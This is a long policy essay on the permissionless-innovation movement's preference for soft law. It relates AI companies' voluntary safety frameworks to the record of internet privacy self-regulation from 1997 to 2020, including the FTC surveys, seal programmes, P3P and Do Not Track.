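# Voluntary Codes Instead of Statutes: Soft Law in the Permissionless Innovation Movement and Its Bearing on AI Safety Frameworks

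## Permissionless innovation, soft law and AI safety frameworks: the background

Permissionless innovation is the view that people should be free to build and use new technologies unless someone shows in advance that a technology will do serious harm, and that society should deal with problems as they appear. Its defenders ("the movement" for short) are mostly libertarian and free-market writers at American research institutes. Since the 1990s they have argued that voluntary codes, industry best practices and negotiated guidelines, which lawyers call soft law, usually govern new technologies better than statutes and licences do.

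Advocates of permissionless innovation were recommending soft law for artificial intelligence before the leading AI companies had written much of it. In August 2022 Adam Thierer, the writer most closely associated with the position, complained in *AI Governance on the Ground vs on the Books* (2022), a post on the Technology Liberation Front blog, that heated debates about formal AI regulation diverted attention from the informal methods already available. Thirteen months later the AI company Anthropic published the first of what are now known as safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for, and which safeguards or pauses follow if it finds them. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had proposed the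 idea in 2023.

The frameworks are close in form to what Thierer had asked for, but much further from it in content. They deal with possible catastrophes, such as AI-assisted biological weapons and attacks on critical computer systems, and Thierer (2016) had argued in *Permissionless Innovation* that basing policy on worst-case scenarios prevents the best-case ones from ever coming about. A writer in this tradition may therefore approve of voluntary codes but think the worry behind these ones misguided. Whether such a writer has to support the frameworks anyway depends on what the movement recommended, how voluntary measures performed in earlier technologies, and how much a person commits to by recommending a type of measure before its contents are known.

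### Who has to prove what

Thierer's book starts from what he calls the "permission question," which is whether the creators of a new technology must get approval from public officials before they develop and deploy it. Supporters of the precautionary principle, as he defines it, think officials should curtail or disallow an innovation until its developers can prove that it will not cause harm. Defenders of permissionless innovation reject this requirement and put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology in advance, who must explain why experiments with it have to stop.

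Suppose a firm has built a delivery drone, and nobody yet has good evidence on how often it will crash. The precautionary principle would keep the drone grounded until the firm produced evidence that it was safe, while permissionless innovation would let it fly until a regulator produced evidence that it was not. Evidence about a new technology is nearly always thin, so the choice of default decides many cases before anyone has argued them. Thierer writes in his 2020 book *Evasive Entrepreneurs*, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), that innovations should generally be considered "innocent until proven guilty".

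Some people use "precaution" in a weaker sense than the strong principle Thierer attacks. The Institute for Policy Innovation's *Permissionless Innovation vs the Precautionary Principle*, which opposes precaution, quotes a milder definition from Britannica, in which the principle "legitimizes the adoption of preventative measures" against potential risks. Someone could accept this definition and still think the regulator should bear the burden of proof. Here the term has the strong sense because that is the one the movement argues against.

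The movement's default also has exceptions. Thierer says permissionless innovation is not an absolutist position, and gives uranium and bazookas as examples of things governments rightly restrict. He writes that precaution might make sense when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, but generally not when it is improbable, psychic, distant, reversible or trivial. For harms in between, he wants officials to weigh costs and benefits case by case, including the benefits a restriction would forgo.

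He objects only to precaution as public policy, which officials mandate and enforce on everybody. He says precautionary steps "may be far more wise" when individuals, families or businesses take them for themselves. A developer that holds back its own model is taking a private precaution, so the 2016 argument is not an objection to it.

### The writers

Thierer has been a resident senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, since 2022. Before that, he spent twelve years at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, and earlier worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and the Heritage Foundation, according to the R Street Institute's *Adam Thierer*. Jennifer Huddleston, a lawyer and former Mercatus colleague of his, is now a senior fellow in technology policy at Cato, according to the Cato Institute's *Jennifer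 Huddleston*. Ryan Hagemann directed technology policy at the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank. The Federalist Society's *Ryan Hagemann* lists him as now a technology policy executive at IBM, and he is the only member of the group who works for a technology company.

Hagemann, Huddleston and Thierer (2019) wrote the movement's main joint article on soft law, *Soft Law for Hard Problems*. They predicted that soft law would become the norm for a great many technologies "for better or worse", and suggested ways to restrain its greatest risks. Neil Chilson, a lawyer and computer scientist, was previously chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. He is now head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies (ITIF, *Neil Chilson*).

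Not all free-market writers share the enthusiasm for soft law. When Huddleston made the case for it in a newspaper column, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, replied with *Limits of ‘Soft Law’ Approach to Tech Regulation*, which opens with the question of whether the regulation of new technology can be voluntary and non-coercive at all. The answer depends largely on the type of soft law, because the term covers instruments that have little in common.

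### From private standards to agency guidance

Thierer (2020), in *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors*, defines hard law as binding rules that a public authority formally issues through accepted procedures. Statutes, regulations and treaties all qualify. A statute that repeals a regulation also qualifies, so deregulation is hard law too.

Most writers borrow their definition of soft law from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Braden Allenby. Hagemann quotes it in the American Action Forum's *What Policymakers Need to Know About “Soft Law”*, where soft law consists of arrangements that "create substantive expectations that are not directly enforceable". A later version, in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, reads "not directly enforceable by the government". The added words allow for enforcement by others, and when soft law is effectively enforced, someone other than the government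 usually does it. Thierer treats soft law as a continuum. The most useful way to order it is by how much of the text the government writes.

Standards that a profession or an industry sets for itself are at the private end of soft law. Marchant, in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), gives the example of stem cell research, where scientists agree on the standards and can revise them without asking a legislature. A laboratory that ignores them breaks no law, but its scientists face the serious penalty of being unable to publish in the top journals, which require authors to show that they have complied.

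This goes beyond self-regulation, in which a firm or an industry writes rules and applies them to itself. In the stem cell case the journals apply the rules, and they have no particular stake in excusing a given laboratory. Marchant stresses that self-regulation is only one part of soft law, and that critics who distrust technology companies often overlook the rest. He also reports that outside checks are rare. He and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a colleague at Arizona State University, collected 634 soft law programmes for AI from around the world, and about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised.

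Codes written through a process that a government convenes fall in the middle of the range. Companies, civil society groups, academics and officials usually try to reach consensus on a set of practices in what is called a multistakeholder process. The participants, not the government, write the code, and they can change it if they agree again. Thierer repeats a common description of this arrangement, "government steers and industry rows". In the United States, the usual convener for new technologies has been the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. In 2016, for example, participants in one NTIA process agreed on privacy guidelines for drones.

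If a company publicly promises to follow a voluntary code and then does not, it has misled its customers, and the FTC can pursue it under the existing general ban on deceptive practices. That ban does not require companies to adopt the code, and a company that never adopts it has no obligations under it.

Agency guidance is the form of soft law closest to hard law. Hagemann's example in his American Action Forum article is the Department of Transportation's guidance on self-driving cars, *Automated Vehicles 3.0*. The department consulted manufacturers, researchers, advocates and state officials, but it wrote the guidance itself and can rewrite or withdraw it without going to Congress. A carmaker that departs from the guidance faces no penalty for that alone. But it knows what the agency wants, and it still has to deal with that agency, which has legal powers over unsafe vehicles.

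That last fact explains why both conservatives and progressives object to soft law. Hagemann reports that conservatives object that it extends the power of administrative agencies, while progressives object that it fails to guard against the excesses of self-regulation. Both complaints can be right because they apply to different ends of the range. An agency with power over a firm's other business can make a suggestion very hard to refuse, which critics call jawboning. A firm that writes, applies and amends its own code does not face that pressure, and may face too little pressure of any kind.

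### What a safety framework contains

Safety frameworks began as private company policies. METR compared the twelve published by December 2025 and found much common structure. All twelve describe measures to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, some form of oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model and could be stolen. Nine set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risks without new protections. Eight state conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

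OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, ties safeguards to what a model can do. One way a model can reach the "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity is by being able to find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. If a model reaches that threshold, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. A lower threshold, "High", requires safeguards against misuse before outside release.

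In *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model it had placed at the Critical level. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested its protections, which it now considered sufficient for release.

OpenAI made all those decisions itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI can also change the rules. Two weeks before the Astra announcement, it said it would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) connected the revision both to Astra and to a security breach by another of the company's models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly opens by describing itself as a "voluntary framework"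 and a living document.

A safety framework on its own is self-regulation in the strict sense. The company writes it, applies it and can amend it. If the company breaks it, the consequences are bad publicity, unhappy staff and customers, and perhaps a legal claim for deception. No third party enforces it the way journals enforce guidelines in stem cell research.

California's Senate Bill 53, in the text that METR reproduces, now requires large frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models) to write, publish and comply with a framework. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for that law, for New York's RAISE Act and for the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic addresses legal requirements that go beyond its voluntary policy in separate documents. A company's framework in 2026 may thus contain some promises it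 is free to drop and others that overlap with its legal duties.

### Tolerating, preferring and endorsing

To say that the movement "supports" voluntary codes can mean that it holds any of at least three attitudes, and someone can easily hold one without the others. For example, one observer of OpenAI's decision to delay Astra might say only that Astra is OpenAI's model and the company may hold it back if it likes. Another might say that it is better for OpenAI to make this decision under its own policy than for a federal agency to make it under a statute. A third might say that OpenAI was right because the danger was real, the threshold was sensible and the delay was worthwhile.

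The first observer tolerates the code. This commits a person to very little, since one can tolerate a code while thinking it a waste of money. Anyone who believes in permissionless innovation should find it easy, because a firm that can release a product without permission can also choose to withhold it.

The second observer makes a comparative judgment, preferring the code to a statute. Most of the movement's general statements about soft law are also comparative and don't depend on what any particular code says. They are less enthusiastic than the movement's reputation suggests. The Mercatus Center's *Soft Law*, which summarises two chapters of *Evasive Entrepreneurs*, calls soft law "superior to precautionary rules" that slow or prevent useful technologies. It then adapts Churchill's remark about democracy, saying that soft law may be the worst form of technological governance except for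 all the others. Thierer calls it a "second-best" solution for fields in which hard law has become difficult to write or less effective, and says that the realistic alternative may often be no governance at all.

The movement's general principles give only limited guidance on whether to endorse the content of a particular code. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely when the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It defines "severe" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These criteria overlap with Thierer's list of harms that might justify precaution, which also includes catastrophe and irreversibility. Much of the disagreement over AI risk is about how likely a harm must be, and the two differ on this. Thierer uses the standard "highly probable", while OpenAI uses "plausible"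 and requires only an identifiable causal pathway to the harm.

Thierer could accept OpenAI's thresholds despite the mismatch, because he drew up his list for governments and allows businesses more room to be cautious on their own account. He could also agree with an entire safety framework and still oppose a law that made it compulsory, since *Permissionless Innovation* warns against turning every sensible ethical norm or industry best practice into a legal requirement.

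## Internet privacy codes, 1997 to 2020

Internet privacy was the first large field in which the American government asked a digital industry to govern itself and then measured the results. In July 1997 the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, a policy paper that set out five principles: the private sector should lead; governments should avoid undue restrictions on online commerce; where government had to act, it should aim for a simple and predictable legal environment; officials should not assume that the old rules for telephones and broadcasting fitted the internet; and the same legal principles should apply across borders. Clinton directed the heads of federal departments to follow these principles (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997).

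The administration offered to support industry's own privacy efforts rather than regulate if companies would tell people what information they collected and why, give them some choice about it, and provide redress for misuse. If industry could not provide effective protection this way, the administration wrote, "we will reevaluate this policy". It added that collecting data from children needed prompt attention, and that government might otherwise have to act.

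The policy was also aimed at the European Union, which had adopted a directive prohibiting transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection. American officials wanted the Europeans to interpret "adequate" flexibly enough to include industry codes.

In January 1998 the Commerce Department and NTIA released a discussion draft on what would count as effective self-regulation. Under the draft, a code needed substantive rules, not just broad statements of policy. Consumers had to know the rules and have some recourse, and companies had to comply. Later critics of the codes mostly applied this test, which industry had known about from the beginning.

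Writers in the movement treat the Framework as a model for later technologies. Thierer called it a "sea change" in his 2020 article on soft law. *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2024), his testimony to a House subcommittee, urged Congress to build its AI policy on the same "winning bipartisan vision". As evidence, he said that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies were American and that it was difficult to name any from Europe. Regulatory restraint may have helped American firms grow, although Europe also differs from the United States in its capital markets, its languages and many other ways. The figures are weak evidence about privacy, since the companies could have grown just as large whether or not they kept their privacy commitments.

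### How the first codes worked

The content of the codes was older than the web. Since 1973, when a US government department published an influential report on data collection, officials in North America and Europe had converged on a short list of fair information practices. A company should give notice of what data it collects and how it uses them, offer a choice about any further uses, let people see and correct their own records, and keep the data secure. The FTC added enforcement as a fifth element, meaning a reliable way to penalise companies that break the rules.

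The simplest code was a privacy policy a company wrote for itself and posted on its website. Trade associations also wrote guidelines for their members. In *Privacy Online*, the first of three FTC reports to Congress on the subject, Landesberg, Levin and colleagues (1998) compared these guidelines with the fair information practices. Most encouraged members to provide notice and some choice, but very few had any means of enforcement. One association made compliance a condition of membership, another provided for non-binding peer review, and the rest only urged members to comply.

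More than eighty companies and trade associations formed the Online Privacy Alliance, which published common guidelines in June 1998. *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (Landesberg and Mazzarella, 1999) reported that the alliance did not monitor its members' compliance or impose sanctions. It left both to seal programmes, private schemes that check a website's practices and let it display a logo if it passes.

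TRUSTe was the first of these. CommerceNet, an industry consortium, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, founded it as a non-profit, and it opened in June 1997. To get the seal for its website, a company signed a licence agreement and accepted TRUSTe's rules on notice, choice, access and security. TRUSTe then watched for changes in the site's privacy statement and planted traceable entries in the site's database to check whether the company removed people who had asked to come off its lists. If TRUSTe suspected a violation, it could call in an outside auditor, and it could refer serious cases to the FTC. By July 1999 it had more than 500 licensees.

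The Better Business Bureaus launched a rival programme, BBBOnLine, in March 1999. Applicants had to complete a compliance questionnaire and agree to take part in a system for resolving consumer disputes. Four months later the programme had received more than 300 applications, and 42 sites were displaying its seal.

On paper, a seal programme met every part of the Commerce Department's test. Its weakness was that it earned fees from the companies it certified, so it lost money if it expelled one.

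Advertising networks were a harder case, because most of the people they tracked had never heard of them. A network can place a cookie, a small identifying file, on the computer of anyone who visits a site that carries its advertisements. It can recognise that computer on every other site it serves and build a profile. At a government workshop in November 1999, leading networks promised to write rules for this practice, and in 2000 they adopted them under the name of the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI). Members agreed to give notice of their profiling and let people opt out. A person who opted out received another cookie, which marked that browser as one the member networks should not target.

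### What the FTC counted

The FTC reported to Congress on online privacy in 1998, 1999 and 2000. It ran its own surveys for the first and third reports. For the second, it relied on two industry-funded studies by Mary Culnan, a professor at Georgetown University. Each year's survey included a broad sample of commercial sites and a group of the most popular ones.

| Survey and sample | Sites | Collect personal data | Any privacy disclosure | Privacy policy | Address all four practices |
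|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, broad | 674 | 92% | 14% | 2% | no comparable figure |
| 1998, most popular | 111 | 97% | 71% | 44% | no comparable figure |
| 1999, broad | 361 | 93% | 66% | 44% | 10% |
| 1999, most popular | 100 | 99% | 93% | 81% | 22% |
| 2000, broad | 335 | 97% | 88% | 62% | 20% |
| 2000, most popular | 91 | 99% | 100% | 97% | 42% |

For the 1998 survey, forty FTC staff members spent two weeks in March visiting 1,402 sites, including separate samples of health, retail, financial and children's sites. Only 14% of the health sites disclosed anything about their information practices, a rate no higher than that of the other sites. One clinic's referral service asked people for their address, their insurer and comments on their medical problems without saying how it would use the answers.

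The results for children's sites moved Congress to act. Of the 212 sites, 89% collected personal information from children, and only 23% told them to ask their parents first. The FTC recommended a statute, and four months later Clinton signed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires sites to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting data from children under 13. COPPA also allows for soft law by letting industry groups submit their own guidelines to the FTC. If the agency approves them, sites that join may go through the group's disciplinary process instead of a formal investigation.

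The FTC gave industry more time to regulate itself on adults' privacy in 1998 and again in 1999. In May 2000, the commissioners voted three to two to ask Congress for a law requiring all consumer-oriented commercial sites to follow the four practices (*Privacy Online*, 2000).

The table's largest change, from 14% to 66% in a single year, is unreliable because the two surveys sampled different kinds of sites. The 1998 sample came from all American commercial sites likely to interest consumers, and small companies ran over a third of them. Culnan drew the 1999 sample from a list of the 7,500 busiest servers. Landesberg and Mazzarella warned that the two could not be compared directly, but the FTC's 2000 report plotted them on one chart. The figures for the most popular sites are a better guide. They show disclosure rising from 71% to 100% in two years, though publicity may have raised the first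 figure, since FTC staff had made it known in 1998 that they would inspect these sites.

Companies quickly began to publish privacy policies, but most sites fell short when FTC staff reviewed them in 2000, even though the standard was generous. A site got credit for access if it let people update a single item, such as an email address. Only a fifth of the broad sample passed on all four practices. When the staff dropped access and security, the two practices that experts found hardest to define, 41% passed.

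Some of the policies were also misleading. One company wrote that it did not sell or rent user information "to anyone", but the same policy listed business partners, sponsors and other outsiders who might receive it. Many companies reserved the right to change their policies at any time. The surveys also covered only the written policies and did not test whether companies followed them. By then the FTC had brought several cases against companies that broke their own policies.

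By 2000, seals appeared on only 8% of sites in the broad sample and 45% of the popular ones. Of the 27 sealed sites in the broad sample, 52% addressed all four practices, compared with 20% of the sample as a whole. The rest of the sealed sites fell short of even the FTC's lenient version of the standard.

### The argument over legislation

The FTC majority supported legislation mainly because it concluded that voluntary efforts alone could not ensure that the rest of the market would follow the good standards industry leaders had adopted. The FTC could punish a company for breaking its privacy policy, but generally could not require a company to have one. The majority also thought that distrust was holding back online commerce, and cited an estimate that privacy concerns had cost retailers as much as $2.8 billion in sales in 1999. It still wanted industry programmes to play a large part under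 such a law.

Commissioner Orson Swindle disagreed with nearly all of this and, in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*, called the report "embarrassingly flawed". He argued that the majority had understated the progress by measuring 2000 against a stricter standard than 1999. He calculated that, on the closest available comparison, the share of sites covering all four practices had risen in one year from 10% to 25% in the broad sample and from 22% to 57% among the popular sites.

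He also thought the majority had set a test that no voluntary code could pass, because self-regulation had never ensured that every member of an industry followed the industry's standards. He faulted the majority for not considering what a law would cost. COPPA had been in force for a month, and the press was already reporting that small sites were dropping their services for children. One lawyer estimated that compliance would cost her clients between $60,000 and $100,000 a year.

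Swindle was right about the missing cost analysis and had a fair point about the comparison. His figures show that the codes were improving quickly, while the majority's show that 75% of sites still lacked them in full. People who think of self-regulation as a process will give more weight to the trend, but people whose data is held by one of those sites may not.

Four of the five FTC commissioners wanted some kind of statute, so they were less divided on legislation than the vote suggests. Commissioner Thomas Leary, who dissented in part, wrote in *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000) that the growing number of inconsistent privacy claims could confuse consumers, and that a law on disclosure would benefit both consumers and vendors.

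Industry disagreed with the FTC. Nextgov's *FTC, senator seek online privacy rules* (2000) quoted Ronald Plesser, a lawyer whose firm represented e-commerce companies, calling the survey "way off base" and saying that the FTC was more interested in regulating than in finding and solving problems. ClickZ's *FTC Recommends Privacy Legislation* described the dispute as largely one between the industry's libertarian views and the consumer protection stance of the FTC and privacy advocates. Congress did not pass a general privacy law in 2000 or in the two decades that followed, so the voluntary codes had a much longer trial than the FTC had wanted.

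### Outside tests of the codes

Benjamin Edelman, then a doctoral student at Harvard, tested whether a seal indicated how a company behaved, which the FTC surveys could not show. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, first circulated in 2006, he compared TRUSTe-certified sites with uncertified ones from a long list of popular websites. He used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that ran automated checks for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. By this measure, 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

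Most certified sites passed, but a visitor who saw the seal had reason to be slightly more suspicious. Edelman attributed this to adverse selection. A dubious site gains much more from a seal than a well-known, honest shop does, so dubious sites will be overrepresented if the certifier does not check applicants carefully. He did not find the same pattern for BBBOnLine, which was more selective. This suggests that the fault lay in how TRUSTe ran its programme, not in the idea of a seal.

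SiteAdvisor's ratings are an imperfect measure of privacy. A site could send a lot of unwanted email and still comply with its own privacy policy, in which case TRUSTe might have been right to certify it. The FTC's case against TRUSTe does not have this problem. In November 2014 the agency charged that TRUSTe, which told the public that it recertified its clients every year, had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. It had also let clients keep describing TRUSTe as a non-profit organisation after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case.

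The 1999 report had praised seal programmes because they would have a third party monitor the companies. Fifteen years later, the FTC had to monitor the third party as well.

The advertising networks' code had a more basic fault. The World Privacy Forum pointed out in *The Network Advertising Initiative* (2007) that the opt-out was itself a cookie. People who cleared their cookies, as anyone worried about tracking was likely to do, deleted their opt-outs and were profiled again. The opt-out also did not stop tracking that did not use ordinary cookies. The NAI had shrunk to a handful of members in the years after its launch, when the prospect of legislation had receded. The World Privacy Forum is an advocacy group, not a neutral observer, but its point about cookies follows from how they work.

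In *Privacy Self Regulation* (2005), Chris Hoofnagle, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, compared the direct marketing industry's voluntary do-not-call list with the FTC's national registry. The industry had run its list since the 1980s. The FTC opened its registry in 2003, and telemarketers had to respect it by law. Within months it had many more numbers on it than the voluntary list had collected in almost two decades. Hoofnagle concluded that people had wanted this protection all along, and that the industry's scheme had been too obscure and too weak to provide it.

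This is good evidence about telephone calls, but it probably makes statutes in general look more effective than they are, because a do-not-call rule is about as simple as a privacy rule can be. A number is either on the list or not, and the person who gets an illegal call knows at once, whereas people whose data a company has passed to a third party usually never find out.

### Codes negotiated under government supervision

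The Obama administration tried to make the codes stronger by involving government in writing them. In February 2012 the White House published a privacy blueprint that asked Congress to enact a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights. The bill's principles updated the older fair information practices, adding, for example, that companies should respect the context in which people had given them data. The administration also wanted companies, advocates and officials to turn these principles into detailed codes through multistakeholder processes. NTIA would convene the processes, and the FTC would enforce the codes against companies that adopted them.

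Congress did not pass the bill of rights, so the codes had to work without the statute that the administration had designed them to build on.

NTIA began with mobile apps, whose privacy policies were hard to read on a small screen. The talks opened in July 2012, and a year later the participants finished a code for a short standard notice telling users what kinds of data an app collects and shares. Thierer counts this among the processes that produced results, and the talks did produce a code. But he gives no figures on how many apps adopted the notice, and the code protects few people if few companies use it. NTIA later used the same method to produce a privacy code for drones.

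The talks on facial recognition broke down in June 2015, when the privacy groups walked out together. Thierer writes that they wanted companies to agree to "comprehensive restraints" on the technology. The groups themselves said they could not get industry to agree even to a bare minimum, which was that a company should get people's permission before using facial recognition to identify them by name as they walk down a public street.

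Companies had less to lose than privacy advocates if the talks failed. Without an agreement, companies could keep using facial recognition as the law already allowed, which in most states meant with few restrictions, while the advocates would get nothing. The advocates could only refuse to endorse the result, and their refusal did not stop the process. The remaining participants finished a set of recommendations in 2016, covering matters such as transparency, data security and giving people some control over sharing.

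A credible threat of legislation would have changed the companies' incentives, but a recent White House effort had shown that the threat was weak. In February 2015 the White House released draft legislation that would have made the principles in the bill of rights binding, while letting companies comply through FTC-approved codes, much as COPPA does. Privacy groups thought the draft was too weak, and industry groups thought it too burdensome. Nobody introduced it in Congress, and the walkout came four months after its release.

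### P3P and Do Not Track

The 1997 Framework predicted that technology would solve many privacy problems. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, agreed. Within days of the Framework's publication, the W3C published a note claiming "an amazing degree of synergy" between the administration's plans and its own work (W3C, 1997).

The main privacy project of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) was the Platform for Privacy Preferences, or P3P. Hardly anyone reads privacy policies, so P3P was meant to let software read them. A website would describe its data practices in a standard code, the user would set some preferences once, and the browser would compare the two automatically on every site. This works only if a large share of sites describe their practices accurately. Few sites added descriptions, and W3C eventually abandoned the project. Thierer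 thinks the reason was probably the number of sites to label. Site owners also had little incentive to do the work, since an honest description might lead browsers to block their cookies.

W3C then turned to Do Not Track, which required less of websites. The browser would send every site a signal that the user did not want to be tracked, and the site would respect it. The FTC endorsed the idea in 2010, and the major browsers added the setting. But industry and privacy advocates negotiated for years without agreeing on what websites had to do when they received the signal. Advertisers were willing to stop showing targeted advertisements to people who sent it, whereas advocates wanted them to stop collecting the data. With no agreed definition and no law requiring them to comply, most websites ignored the signal.

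An industry programme, YourAdChoices, remained. It lets people adjust the advertising they see from member companies. Thierer notes that it covers only those companies and does not offer the comprehensive blocking that Do Not Track would have allowed.

He also cites a 2019 estimate that one in four American internet users had installed an ad blocker. Ad blockers work without a website's cooperation, which may be why they spread when P3P and Do Not Track did not. Many people install them because they find advertisements annoying, so privacy explains only part of their popularity. Still, they are the best evidence in this history for the hope expressed in the Framework that technology could help, although they did not depend on a voluntary code.

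### Privacy officers and the FTC backstop

The most serious defence of the American approach is that its critics overlooked how companies managed privacy in practice. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, legal scholars at Berkeley, argued in a 2011 article that privacy "on the ground" was in better shape than the law "on the books" suggested. They interviewed leading corporate privacy officers, the executives responsible for how a company handles personal data. According to Thierer's summary, they found that a profession had emerged with its own training, certification and networks, and that its members were working out best practices and putting substantial effort into managing privacy, which a survey of website policies would not have detected.

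Thierer adds that the profession kept growing after they wrote. Membership of its main association rose from 20,000 in 2015 to 50,000 in 2019. But during those years, European companies and their American competitors were also preparing for the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's strict privacy statute, which took effect in 2018. Thierer acknowledges that privacy officers were responding to foreign hard law as well as American soft law, and that the two are difficult to separate. Interviews with leaders of the field are also likely to show it at its best.

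Bamberger and Mulligan credited the FTC as well as voluntary effort. In a passage that Thierer quotes, they described how the agency had actively used its power over unfair and deceptive practices by issuing guidance and bringing cases. A privacy officer can cite those cases when asking for money for a compliance programme.

The FTC backs up the voluntary system by bringing cases under the ban on deceptive practices. A company charged with breaking its own privacy policy usually settles by accepting a consent decree, an order that binds it for years. Breaking the order can lead to heavy penalties. Facebook settled deception charges in 2012, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion because the FTC found that it had violated the settlement.

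The FTC brought hundreds of privacy and data security cases in this way over two decades, including actions against Google, Twitter and Microsoft. Other companies read the settlements to learn what the agency expected. Some scholars called the result a new common law of privacy, though Thierer prefers to call it a new soft law of privacy. His label overstates the role of soft law, because companies took the settlements seriously on account of the FTC's power to enforce a 1914 statute.

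The parts of the voluntary system that did best were all backed by legal enforcement or the threat of legislation. Privacy policies spread while the FTC was surveying websites and Congress was considering bills, and they continued to matter because the FTC could hold companies to them. Children's codes operated under COPPA. TRUSTe's failure to recertify its clients had consequences because the FTC treated TRUSTe's claims as promises. P3P and Do Not Track had no comparable support, because ignoring a browser's signal was not deceptive unless the company had promised to honour it.

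Companies' own interests and promises mattered as well as the backstop. They had commercial reasons to reassure their customers, and they had written the policies that the FTC enforced. Swindle made a version of this argument in 2000, when he asked why enforcement against broken privacy policies was not sufficient. Such enforcement often was sufficient for companies that had made clear promises.

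But this kind of backstop also gives companies a reason to be vague, since precise claims about their practices are easier to prove false and a company that promises little runs little risk. The contradictory policies that FTC staff found in 2000 may have been the result of careless drafting, but they also suited companies that wanted to reassure customers without committing themselves.

Thierer worries instead that the backstop may be too strong. The FTC recommended practices through workshops, reports and even blog posts, without making clear whether the recommendations were binding. He asks where advice ends and threats begin, and whether it is fair to hold companies to best practices that never went through formal rule-making. If soft law works because an agency can punish those who ignore it, it has some of the features of regulation that the movement dislikes, without the usual procedural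 protections.

### California's statute and Thierer's verdict

After repeated defeats in Congress, privacy advocates turned to the states. California passed the California Consumer Privacy Act in 2018, and it took effect in 2020. It gives Californians the right to find out what personal information a business holds about them, have it deleted, and stop the business from selling it. These rights resemble the notice, access and choice that the FTC had been asking websites to offer voluntarily since 1998, but the Act requires the businesses it covers to provide them.

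Thierer published his assessment the same year. He was sympathetic to soft law and had taken part in some of the negotiations, but he did not claim that it had succeeded in privacy. He wrote that industry-led technical efforts such as P3P "have not achieved much success", and that it was impossible to know how much the FTC's informal guidance had influenced companies, though it seemed to have had some effect. New statutes might make many of the voluntary measures moot, but if the courts struck down the state laws, soft law might have to fill the gaps again. He concluded that the history of soft law in this field "remains in flux".

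## How the movement made soft law its doctrine, 2014 to 2022

Privacy was one of four fields that Thierer examined in his 2020 article on soft law. By then he and his colleagues treated soft law as the normal way to govern a new technology, but they had not done so at first. In the 2014 first edition of *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer was mainly concerned with the burden of proof. He mentioned voluntary self-regulation as one of several "bottom-up" remedies he preferred to official commands, along with education, social pressure and the enforcement of existing law.

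The revised edition of 2016 has a chart of possible responses to technological risk. Thierer put prohibition at the precautionary end, followed by "anticipatory regulation", which includes licences and administrative mandates. The permissionless side has resilience (preparing people to cope with a risk) and adaptation (learning to live with it through experience). He classed self-regulation as resilience, but "industry guidance" as anticipatory regulation, next to permits. The chart does not define "industry guidance", though the items near it suggest he meant guidance that officials issue to an industry. Four years later, agency guidance was the first item on his list of soft law mechanisms.

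In 2016 Thierer still hoped to make hard law keep up with technology. He proposed that every new technology law or regulation should expire within two years unless policymakers renewed it, and that they should repeal any existing one they could not justify. To warn of the harm slow regulation can do, he told the story of Free World Dialup, an American start-up that offered free calls over the internet in the early 2000s. Its lawyers asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, to confirm that telephone rules did not apply to it. The FCC agreed after 18 months, which was fast for the agency. Meanwhile, Skype's founders, who were abroad, had gone ahead without asking and gained a two-year lead. The story comes from Jonathan Askin, the start-up's lawyer, and companies lose to rivals for many reasons, but it illustrates why Thierer objects to making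 innovators ask permission.

A legislature has to pass expiry dates. By 2020 Thierer had concluded that deregulation had become as rare as new regulation, and for the same reasons. He suggested that soft law might become a "second-best alternative" for people who had wanted deregulation.

*Soft Law for Hard Problems*, which circulated from 2018, was the movement's main statement of the change. In it, Hagemann and colleagues described "the twilight of the traditional regulatory system" and its gradual replacement by informal mechanisms. Writing for the American Action Forum, Hagemann compared these mechanisms to the *mos maiorum*, the unwritten custom that guided public life in ancient Rome. He said American agencies had come to rely on informal mechanisms for automated vehicles, drones, internet-connected devices and advanced medical technology. A reader could accept this account of the trend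 without approving of it.

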